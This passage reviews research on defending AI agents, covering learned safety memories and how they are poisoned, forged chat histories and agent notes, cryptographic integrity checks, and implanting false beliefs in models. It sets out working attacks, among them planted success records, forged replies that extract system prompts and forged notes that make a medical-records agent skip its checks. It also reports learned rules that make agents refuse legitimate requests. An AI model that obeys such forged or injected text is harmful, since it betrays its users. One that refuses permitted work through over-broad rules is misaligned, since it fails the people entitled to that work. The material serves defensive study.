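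An attacker may be able to exploit a lesson without having influenced how the agent learned it. For example, if an agent has learned from ordinary work to update tests that conflict with a program, someone could submit a program with a broken safeguard and wait for the agent to rewrite the test that catches it. None of the five studies tried this. Liang and colleagues propose storing each memory with the situation it came from, and asking the user before relying on a remembered preference to permit an irreversible action, but they did not test either measure.

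## Safety lessons kept in memory

An agent that learns rules from its own work can also learn them from attacks. If a forged email once led the payments assistant to pay a fake supplier, a record of the fraud might help it recognise the next attempt.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SED that stores safety lessons in memory without changing the agent's weights. After each task, a judge model reads what the agent did and decides whether it caused harm. If it did, another model writes a policy that states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond. Before each later task, SED retrieves the three most relevant policies and any general rules that cover them, and adds them all to the agent's system prompt.

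With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, SED cut attack success from 49.0% to 0.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. The best rival defence cut it to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, the same as without SED. An adaptive jailbreak method succeeded 50% of the time against the undefended model, 35% against the best fixed defence and 8% against SED.

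The AgentDojo figure may be optimistic. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, point out that the released code for this test uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes SED learns from. A deployed system would have to rely on the judge instead.

In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined written safety lessons with a small guard model that they retrained during use. Of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended unsafely when both parts stayed fixed and 18.0% when the system updated its written lessons after each task. Retraining the guard as well lowered the rate to 14.0%, compared with 24.1% for the best competing method. Task success rose from 44% to 75% with the written lessons and to 76% with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from the written lessons, although the system received the benchmark's verdict after every task.

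### Storing a harmless request beside each attack

A record of an attack shows the model what to refuse, but not which similar requests to accept. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory that stores both. Membrane is a guard, a separate model that reads each request and either passes it to the protected model or refuses it. Each memory entry lists the conditions for refusal and describes a similar request the guard should allow. For the payee rule, the refusal conditions might describe an email claiming that someone has already checked a supplier, and the allowed request might be an honest one to add a supplier after a logged phone call.

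Membrane indexes its entries by the attacker's technique, such as persuasion or disguised wording, so that one entry can cover many topics. It learns from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A planning model decides whether to create, revise or delete an entry, or to leave the memory unchanged, and ordinary code rejects duplicates and badly formed entries. When a new request arrives, Membrane retrieves candidate entries, a model discards the irrelevant ones, and the guard judges the request with the rest in its context.

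Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests to a chatbot, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. On AgentHarm, they measured whether the model described how it would do the task, not whether it carried out the task. The table shows ranges across six jailbreak methods.

| Benchmark | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, Membrane | Harmless requests refused, Membrane |
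|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 77–94% | 0–22% | 3–6% |
| AgentHarm | 96–100% | 1–53% | 7–14% |

On AgentHarm, the rival defences refused between 28% and 85% of harmless requests. Some stopped more attacks than Membrane, but only by refusing many more harmless requests. Membrane was weakest against persuasion, which succeeded 53% of the time on AgentHarm.

The paired entries mainly keep Membrane from refusing harmless requests. When the researchers stopped Membrane from learning from pairs, refusals of harmless requests on AgentHarm rose from 6% to 26%, while attack success rose only from 26% to 28%. The low refusal rate also depends on the base model. The results in the table all come from Qwen3-8B, and with four other base models, Membrane refused between 11% and 48% of AgentHarm's harmless requests. The largest of them, Qwen3-32B, stopped more attacks than Qwen3-8B but refused at least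 35% of harmless requests under every attack method.

To test whether lessons carry over to unseen attacks, the researchers let Membrane learn from one jailbreak method and then used the others against it. They scored the results with

F = 2bh / (b + h)

where b is the share of attacks blocked and h is the share of harmless requests allowed. On HarmBench, the average score was 80.8% against unseen methods and 92.8% against the method Membrane had learned from. On AgentHarm, the scores were 69.5% and 79.0%. These results are the source of the claim that Membrane keeps 87% to 88% of its performance on unseen attacks, which does not mean that it blocks that share of them.

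Membrane can also keep learning after a new attack appears. In one AgentHarm test, a persuasion method it had never seen succeeded 74% of the time at first. After Membrane learned from a stream of such attacks, the rate fell to 35%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 17%. These refusals rose in 11 of the 12 tests of this kind.

Training the same lessons into the guard's weights stopped more new kinds of attack than keeping them in memory, but it also made the guard refuse more harmless requests. On HarmBench, a guard trained on the other attack methods let through about 1% of attacks of a new kind, compared with 13% for a Membrane memory that kept learning as those attacks arrived. The trained guard refused 18% to 20% of harmless requests, while Membrane refused 4% to 5%.

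### Poisoning a safety memory

An attacker could try to corrupt Membrane's memory to get harmful requests accepted or harmless ones refused. Choi and colleagues tested both on HarmBench, with up to 20% of entries poisoned. They simulated one attacker who could influence only the feedback Membrane learns from and another who could write entries directly into the memory.

Neither attacker got many more harmful requests past the guard. Attack success was 2.1% with a clean memory and never exceeded 2.5% with a poisoned one. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the guard's prompt, which presents retrieved entries as background information, not as decisions to follow. Refusals of harmless requests rose more, from 10.8% to 15.4% when the attacker gave false feedback and to 32.1% when the attacker had direct access to the store.

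Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval kept the directly written ones out of the guard's context and brought refusals back to 10.8%. This defense needs a reliable record of where each entry came from. It would not stop the attacker who supplies false feedback, because entries that Membrane writes through its normal learning process get full weight. Choi and colleagues also did not test the attacker closest to full-context control, who can write to the store, knows the guard's instructions and adds false exceptions to the harmless part of an entry. The 2.5% figure therefore does not show how Membrane would perform against that attacker.

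### When memories of success and failure conflict

Membrane's lessons guide a separate guard, whereas *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested agents that themselves remember how an earlier attack ended. The memory held a record of a similar harmful request that had failed, one that had succeeded, or both. Han ran 320 trials with these memories, using Claude Code and OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model.

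The table shows how often the agent at least partly complied with the harmful request. The four combinations differ in the agent used, how strongly a label warned about the incoming message, and whether the message contained a false claim that it came from the user.

| Combination | No memory | Attack failed | Attack succeeded | Both, success stored first | Both, failure stored first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
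| Claude Code, strong warning | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Code, strong warning, false sender | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak warning | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenClaw, strong warning | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 40.0% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

Agents were much harder to attack with a memory of failure and much easier with a memory of success. When they had both memories, in either order, the average rate was close to the rate without any memory.

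An attacker who can add one contrary memory can cancel most of a safety lesson's effect without finding or deleting the lesson. On average, adding a record of success to a record of failure raised harmful compliance from 6% to more than 40%. In OpenClaw with the weak warning, the agent was easier to attack with both memories (80% and 90%) than with no memory (55%). An attacker could obtain a record of success by succeeding once or by planting a false account through a document.

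Han placed the records directly in memory and used at most one of each kind. So the results do not show whether ten memories of failure would outweigh one of success, or whether a planted record would reach the context from a large store.

The overall difference between success and failure is too large to be chance, but the other results are less precise. Each memory condition has 80 trials, with only 20 for each combination. Han, the sole author, chose the four combinations after seeing their results without memory and did not rerun the no-memory trials for comparison. Combinations with extreme first results may therefore have moved back towards the average for reasons unrelated to memory.

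Labeling a planted memory as untrusted might weaken it. In Han's earlier work, the model refused in every trial when the memory of a successful attack carried this label. Han did not test whether the label would also remove the benefit of a memory of failure.

Han also did not test whether a memory of failure makes the agent refuse legitimate requests. A separate experiment with warning labels suggests that it could. Claude Code with GLM-5.3 completed all 20 legitimate requests to add a calculator tool without a label, but refused all 20 with the strong warning. The same warning did not lower OpenClaw's completion rate in any test.

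### Attackers who know the design

Starting every task with an empty safety memory keeps old records from weakening a defence. ShadowMem, described by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, does this. It is designed to stop attacks that spread a harmful goal over many harmless-looking steps. As the agent works, a small model keeps separate notes on what the user wants and anything suspicious. Before each action, a judge reads the notes and decides whether to allow it. The researchers trained both parts to keep useful evidence and make correct decisions, so the lessons that last from one task to the next are stored in the weights.

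In the first set of tests, the attacker was the agent's user. Before training, ShadowMem stopped every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate task. After training, 8.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. The researchers then gave attackers more knowledge of the defence.

| Attacker's knowledge and target | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
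|---|---|---|
| Does not know about ShadowMem | 0% | 8.3% |
| Knows the design, targets the notes | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Knows the design, targets the judge | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Knows the design, targets both | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Also reads the judge's reasons | Not reported | 12.5–16.7% |
| Also reads the notes | Not reported | 12.5–25.0% |

The untrained version's perfect score did not predict how it would perform against an informed attacker. It had blocked everything before, but then let through up to 37.5% of attacks. Training made the defence more useful and harder to manipulate. In the last two rows, the higher figure comes from a more capable automated attacker.

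These percentages come from a small test. They are consistent with 24 attacks and 18 legitimate tasks, in which case 8.3% and 12.5% differ by a single attack. For two successes in 24 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1% to 27%.

In the second set of tests, the attacker could change only the text that tools returned, not the user's requests. The trained ShadowMem stopped every attack designed for long tasks, even when the attacker could read the judge's reasons and the notes. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 59.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 62.2% without the defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that ShadowMem did better here because the user's original request stayed genuine, so the notes had a reliable basis for comparison with the attacker's text.

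Neither set of tests covers a false memory planted in an earlier session, an attack the researchers say ShadowMem is not meant to stop.

### A genuine attack that teaches too broad a rule

An attacker can also exploit a safety memory by letting it learn from a real attack. Agents can draw too broad a rule from an attack, just as they do from ordinary work. Suppose a forged email gets the assistant to pay a fake supplier. The correct lesson is to refuse payments to new suppliers when the request comes only from an untrusted email. If the system instead learns to refuse all payments to new suppliers, it will block every legitimate first payment as well as the next forgery.

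Noor and Jiang produced this kind of failure in SED, using AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat. The attacker hid an instruction in text the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. When the agent obeyed, SED correctly labeled the episode harmful and wrote a policy. That policy often treated adding or inviting people as dangerous in itself, even when the user had asked for it.

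The researchers compared SED with and without this one episode in its memory. Without the episode, the agent using Nemotron completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, but with it, the agent completed only 18 (36%). In a second batch, it completed 52%. In every affected run, the agent refused at least one legitimate request but handled unrelated tasks as before. The original attack failed in all 60 further attempts, so someone who measured only attack success would have concluded that the defence was working perfectly.

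Further attacks did not broaden the rule. As the agent did more ordinary work, it completed a larger share of the legitimate requests, but still only about 60% to 65%, and the rule stayed in memory.

This attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. The agents that most need a defence like SED are therefore the most exposed to this attack.

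More direct attempts to corrupt SED all failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get an attacker's instructions copied into a policy, to crowd out a useful policy, and to turn related policies into an unsafe general rule. They also tried to hide a harmful result by splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and to fool the judge with false evidence. The false evidence failed in all ten attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, but the ten failures suggest that SED is better at rejecting false evidence than at learning the right rule from a real attack.

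SED can also learn an overly broad rule without an attacker. The judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

They tested two remedies. The first borrows Membrane's method and shows the policy writer a similar harmless request alongside the attack. The second checks each new policy against automatically generated legitimate requests and has the system rewrite it if it is too broad.

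| Condition | Legitimate requests completed, Nemotron | Legitimate requests completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad policy | 52% | 44% |
| With a harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With a test of each new policy | 88% | 60% |
| Without the harmful episode | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies helped without letting the original attack succeed, but neither was better on both models. The agent still refused some requests that the policy correctly allowed, because it applied the policy too cautiously.

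### When a safety memory is worth its cost

Whether a safety memory is worth having depends on how common attacks are and how much each kind of error costs. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks, s the reduction in attack success and r the increase in refusals of legitimate requests. If a successful attack costs H and a refused legitimate request costs L, the memory is worth having when

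a × s × H > (1 − a) × r × L

Against one of the six jailbreak methods on AgentHarm, Membrane lowered attack success from 97.7% to 26.3% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 8.9%. If one request in a thousand is an attack, then

H / L > (0.999 × 0.089) / (0.001 × 0.714) ≈ 125

A successful attack would have to do about 125 times as much harm as a refused request. This is plausible for a large payment, where a refusal may cause only a short delay, but less so for an assistant that answers general questions.

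An attacker can make the memory do more harm than good without getting another attack through. In Noor and Jiang's first batch, the overly broad rule stopped 64% of legitimate requests to add or invite people. Even if the rule blocked every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, a successful attack would have to be about 640 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal for the rule to be worth keeping. A company might reasonably switch off such a defence, which would leave it open to the original attack.

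The case for safety memories is strongest when similar attacks recur. Choi and colleagues point out that a system can add a lesson between requests, whereas updating a trained guard requires retraining and new tests.

One reason not to rely on a safety memory is that its protection depends on who can write to it, which entries the system retrieves and whether the model applies them correctly. Another is that the best results come from tests in which the attacker had no control over the stored lessons. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend using Membrane alongside access controls and monitoring.

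## Forged conversation history

A safety memory is only one part of what a model reads. An attacker who can rewrite the conversation can also change the model's own earlier answers. In the payments example, they could delete the model's request for a phone call and insert a reply confirming that the call took place. When the employee next asks for the transfer, the model responds to a false history in which it has already followed the payee rule.

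### Why the text cannot show who wrote it

Because a model's output depends only on its weights and context, a forged reply that matches a genuine one word for word has the same effect. The label that marks a message as the model's own is also part of the context, so whoever assembles the context controls the label.

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, argue that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests from users, but not to question messages attributed to the models themselves. The paper, first released in July 2025, is unfinished. It includes sample images from one Google model but no success rates.

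*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the role label around a passage, such as "user" or "tool", from a model's internal activity. They used the same training passages under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then put a whole conversation under the user's label. In one open model, the classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text.

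When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied about 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the requests alone. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Putting the same arguments in a different style cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

Models can recognise their own text to some extent. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared five chat models on answers to the same questions. Each model was more certain about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested.

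In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report a forgery. They asked models about simple preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejects. When asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the forgery in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never misidentified its own text as inserted in this test. With the most helpful form of questioning, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning.

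However, models rarely mentioned a forgery unless asked, and they relied partly on style to detect one. Claude models noticed more insertions when another model had reworded them, and fewer when the insertions imitated the target model's own answers. An attacker could therefore use the same model to write the forgery. Models can also disown their own work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its successful work on a set of programming tasks. A model that rejected every unfamiliar reply would also reject the invented examples that developers legitimately supply.

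### Website chatbots that accept forged messages

Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made component that connects the site to a commercial model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 such plugins on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each new message, without checking whether the visitor had changed it. Seven of the eight accepted forged system messages as well as forged replies from the chatbot. None of the eight showed the forgeries in the website owner's dashboard.

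The researchers tested 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, trying to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. The forged messages also contained fuller instructions than the plain request, so forgery alone does not explain the difference.

A laboratory test made a fairer comparison by placing the same attacker instructions in either the user's message or a forged reply. It covered 11 commercial models, with ten attempts on each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the system prompt told the chatbot to keep to its role.

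| Attacker's aim | Instructions in the user's message | Instructions in a forged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 38% |
| Make the chatbot write unrelated code | 0% | 38% |
| Misuse a tool that sends staff notifications | 38% | 67% |

The stricter system prompt stopped the first two attacks only while the attacker was limited to the user's role. Kaya and colleagues reported that forged histories increased unintended behaviour, such as writing code, three- to eightfold overall. After they reported the flaw, the maker of the most popular plugin fixed it. The second most popular plugin began to log a warning but still accepted forged messages.

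A website can avoid the problem by keeping the history on its own server, as some of the other plugins did. The visitor can still write anything in their own messages, but cannot forge messages from the chatbot.

### Forged records of earlier reasoning

Some agents also keep notes about their own decisions to avoid repeating work. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (July 2026), Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues tested an attacker who can add notes to this store but cannot change the model or its system prompt. The attacker first adds three notes claiming that a required safety check is already complete, then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

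An agent that imports medical records skipped its checks in all 50 trials with each of three models. The attack succeeded in 52% of trials against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that these two agents resisted more often because they could also see relevant evidence, such as search results or product listings. The medical agent had nothing in its context that contradicted the forged notes.

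The repetition also defeated A-MemGuard, the defence that looks for records inconsistent with the rest, because the forged notes had become the majority. Each note included a label giving its source, and a provenance filter that trusted those labels accepted the forgeries because the attacker had labelled them as verified work by the agent.

The researchers' own defence looks for signs of forgery, such as a note that cites more past runs than the store contains. It reduced attack success to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 genuine notes. In a preliminary test, it gave little protection against an attacker who knew how it worked.

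### Hashes and signatures in a three-message conversation

A reliable provenance record needs something the attacker cannot forge. Suppose an employee asks the assistant in message m₁ to pay a new supplier. In m₂ the assistant replies that someone must phone the supplier first, and in m₃ the employee promises to call tomorrow. The software around the model can protect this record with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length.

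1. After the third message, the software computes a code for the whole conversation, d = H(m₁, m₂, m₃), and stores it.
2. Overnight, an attacker replaces m₂ with a reply, m₂′, which confirms that the call took place.
3. Before the model answers again, the software computes d′ = H(m₁, m₂′, m₃) from the stored messages.
4. The codes d and d′ differ, so the software discards the altered conversation and restores the last good copy.

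Even a one-letter change to the text produces a different hash, and cryptographers know of no practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can overwrite both m₂ and d can replace d with a matching hash d′, and the check will pass.

A digital signature deals with this by using a secret key. The software computes a signature from d with the key and stores it with d. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can make a new one. The attacker can still compute d′ but cannot sign it without the secret key.

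Signatures alone do not stop an attacker from restoring an old version of the conversation. The attacker could delete m₂ and m₃ and put back the genuine signature made after m₁, which would still match. To detect this, the software needs a record of which version is the latest. It can keep that record in a ledger, a log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

All of these methods show only that a text is unchanged, so a false statement can still pass. If the employee falsely writes in m₃ that they have phoned the supplier, the software will sign that message too. The payment system needs separate evidence that the call happened, such as the phone system's log. Similarly, the forged notes in the medical-records test would get valid signatures if the software signed everything that entered memory through its normal route.

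### What the coverage theorem guarantees

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, November 2026) describes what checks of this kind can and cannot catch. It groups attacks by where an attacker must be able to make changes for them to work.

| Place of attack | In the payee example | Check | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored history | A forged reply confirms the phone call | Compare the history with its stored hash | Catches every change and never flags an unchanged history |
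| Supplied content | A forged document claims to come from the finance department | Compare the document's source with a list of expected sources | Catches forgeries that show up in the source record |
| Instructions | The current message orders the assistant to treat the supplier as confirmed | Filter the instruction | None |

The coverage theorem applies to attacks that work through a single change in one place. Under the theorem, the first two checks catch the attacks described in their rows, and neither raises a false alarm about a change somewhere else. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that much of this follows from their definitions, because they assign each attack to the place where protection would stop it.

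The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot change the stored hashes or the list of expected sources, or obtain the secret keys. When the researchers let the attacker replace the stored hash as well as the history, the check detected none of 20 attacks. They also assume that the software running the checks works as intended. An attacker with full-context control can break that assumption by sending text to the model after the checks have run, or by calling the model without them.

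Similarly, if an attacker takes over the supplier's real email account, a false message sent from it will pass the source check because its source record is genuine. The theorem does not cover this case.

For instructions, the researchers argue that no check outside the model can catch every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument, which they call informal, wrongly assumes that a filter can't distinguish two prompts that have the same effect but different wording. The conclusion is still plausible, because the same sentence can be a legitimate order from a manager or an attack from a stranger.

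### Results from 3,249 sessions

Giovanny and colleagues tested eight kinds of defence in 3,249 sessions with Gemini, GPT and GLM models, though they did not run every defence on every model. In a standard session of 15 turns, the attacker introduced a false claim at the fifth turn, such as that Kyoto is the legal capital of Japan. A judge model then classified each later answer as adopting the claim or not.

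The hash check detected all 126 altered histories with Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It flagged none of the 600 sessions with unaltered histories. Testing a second model adds little evidence, because the check doesn't use the model's answers and would give the same result with any model.

The comparison of the defences shows how differently they behave.

| Defence | Altered histories flagged | Override instructions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
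|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, signature or ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four older prompt-injection defences | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Refusal of anything that looks like an override | Not tested | 100% | 40–100% |
| Provenance-based separation, two versions | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The older defences raised false alarms because they reacted to phrases that also occur in ordinary conversation. The 35% to 50% range comes from only 20 harmless sessions per defence, so the true rates could be much lower or higher. It also reflects how the researchers built these defences. Delimiter isolation, for example, normally only marks outside text and does not flag anything. Flagging did not stop the attack in this comparison, and the model still abandoned its original task in 88% to 97% of the sessions with override instructions.

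Provenance-based separation accepts instructions only from an authenticated channel and treats other text as data. With this defence, models adopted the false claim in at most 1.2% of answers. For each version, it flagged none of 40 harmless sessions, half of which contained wording that resembled an override, but this result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 7%. The researchers added this part of the study after finalising their original plan and describe it as exploratory. Rewording defeated some of the instruction checks.

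Detecting an altered history did not always change the model's answers. In the team's earlier tests without a defence, models adopted the false claim in 0.1% to 5.6% of answers when the attacker rewrote the history, compared with 84% to 94% when the attacker used an override instruction. With the hash check, GLM-4.5-Air adopted the claim in 2.7% and 4.7% of answers in the two kinds of history attack, close to its undefended rates of 2.5% and 5.6%.

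Most of the false claims contradicted well-known facts, so the models could use their training to reject them. These low rates therefore do not show that forged histories are usually harmless, since a forged history can also contain claims that a model cannot check against its training, such as whether somebody phoned a supplier yesterday. The medical agent likewise could not know from its weights whether an earlier check had taken place.

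Two further tests used more effective attacks. In 35 cases modelled on MemSecBench, the hash check reduced adoption of the attacker's claim from 77% to 37%. In ten cases with false documents, adoption fell from 70% to zero when the system checked sources, because the planted documents had no source record.

Responses were also slower with the protection in place. The median response time rose by 12% with Gemini and 14% with GLM, exceeding the 5% limit the team had set in advance. The hashing takes only microseconds, so the delay probably comes from elsewhere in the system or from variation in the models' response times.

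The checks flagged none of the 120 sessions in which attacks combined harmless-looking pieces, because each piece can have a valid hash and a genuine source. Gemini adopted a claim in 20% of answers when the claim was split into three pieces, and in 34% when it was split into ten.

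## Lessons trained into the weights and challenged from the prompt

Hashes and source checks cannot catch text that an attacker adds after the checks have run, but that attacker still cannot change the model's weights. If a developer has trained the payee rule into the payments assistant, the attacker has to use text to argue against the rule, order the model to ignore its training, or outweigh that training with contrary content.

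Most experiments on this use false facts instead of useful rules. When a model starts to state a false fact it used to reject, the researchers know their intervention caused the change.

### Three ways to give a model a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used each of three methods to give the open model Llama 3.3 70B the same 24 false facts, one at a time.

The simplest method was a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

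A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights directly. It finds where the model stores a link between two things, such as cakes and an oven temperature of 350°F, and overwrites that link with a new one, such as cakes and 450°F.

Synthetic document fine-tuning began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, for about $80 per fact. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, Llama was more likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

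The facts fell into four groups, according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but contradicts specialist knowledge |
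| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | None, because the training data end earlier |

Facts from after the cutoff are the weakest test. The original model already treated many of them as plausible, and the published list includes at least one real event, the June 2025 attacks on state lawmakers in Minnesota.

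### How the facts held up under challenge

Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the model used each fact in ordinary work. For the cake fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They then challenged the fact in four ways:

- The system prompt told the model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
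- The researchers asked the model to find the error in a text that stated the fact.
- Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.
- A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, received instructions to think for longer and look for contradictions.

A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

| Test | Fact in the prompt | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
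|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Frequent, except for egregious facts | Rare | Frequent, except for egregious facts |
| Warning about false training | Large fall in belief | Failed | Small fall |
| Search for the error | Large fall | Failed | Held, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave up the fact | Failed | Held for most facts |
| Longer reasoning | Not tested | Not tested | No consistent effect |

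The prompted model was hard to tell apart from the one trained on documents in ordinary work, but the two differed when challenged. One false fact reversed the result of a 2022 vote on abortion rights in Kansas. When the researchers told the prompted model to answer according to what it actually believed, it gave the true result. The model trained on documents repeated the false result and added the percentages.

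Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had evidently kept its old knowledge, and whether it used that or the false law depended on the form of the question.

The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training helped to predict which facts would hold, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Egregious facts also needed more varied documents. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the total amount of training constant, made little difference to the more plausible facts but reduced belief in one egregious fact, about an invented programming practice, from 80% to 50%.

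Longer reasoning did not help the model find its mistake. It gave up the false fact in at most 10% of cases, even when explicitly told to question its knowledge. The test went up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. Larger models held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues describe the method as a partial success because of its results on the egregious facts.

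None of these challenges was a fully adaptive attack. The debating model responded to each answer, but nobody searched hundreds of times for text that would break a particular belief, as Nasr and colleagues did against published defences.

### Evidence moved the models more than argument

Slocum and colleagues found a reliable way to substantially weaken a model's belief in trained-in false facts. They ran the model as a simulated agent and gave it a web search result that described the truth in detail. Pointing out a contradiction between the false fact and other knowledge had not worked, because the model usually found a vague way to accept both.

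When the researchers gave the original model a search result that supported the false account, it moved about as far in the wrong direction for most kinds of fact. The earlier movement toward the truth therefore does not mean that the search result had helped the model recall what was true. Both results reflect the tendency to follow the context that Jeripity Venkata measured with single false sentences.

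The effect also depended on where the model read the account. The same account had the least effect in the system prompt, more when a user presented it confidently, and the most in a web document. An attacker who can only write documents may therefore be best placed to change a factual belief, even though the operator's instructions have more formal authority. For the payments assistant, a convincing page about a new industry standard for checking suppliers could do more damage than an order to skip the phone call.

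Trained-in lessons can also be hard for honest people to correct. Slocum and colleagues tested models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model that was only acting as if a false fact were true often stopped doing so, but the model trained on documents kept to many of the subtle false facts and false news events.

Warnings in the training documents gave surprisingly little protection. Each document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and false, and some versions also listed the errors. The notices weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. It still learned the more plausible ones, even though it could recognise the notice when asked about it. A provenance label that makes a model cautious while it reads a document may therefore do little if a developer later trains on that document.

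Training the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend false claims were true prevented it from believing them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers.

### Why a belief score may not predict behaviour

All these tests depend on what counts as a belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that a researcher can check, which makes measurement the main weakness of this work. The gravity example shows such tendencies without a clear belief.

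Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. These generally classified the implanted facts as true, whether the facts came from a prompt or from documents. A stricter version, trained on other implanted facts, detected most of them but missed all the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. A classifier may also pick up traces of artificial training documents, so a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the facts.

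A further problem with rules is that a model can accept one without acting on it. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the attitudes models expressed when asked directly, but not their behaviour in later tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political preferences did influence their behaviour in later tasks.

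The two findings are compatible. A model can use an oven temperature directly in a recipe, whereas a document about factory farming changes how it does a task only if it draws a practical conclusion from the document. The payee rule doesn't contradict the model's existing knowledge, so it should be fairly easy to teach as a fact about how companies work, but the assistant might still not insist on the phone call. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and acknowledge that beliefs about what one ought to do may behave differently.

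### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a single model that would accept any fact placed between special markers in its system prompt. They wanted it for safety tests in which a model must believe something false about its situation.

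The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was trained on documents about many false facts. Each document's fact appeared between the markers, before the document. In the tests, the markers contained a fact the model had never seen in training.

| Number of training facts | Belief rate for new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

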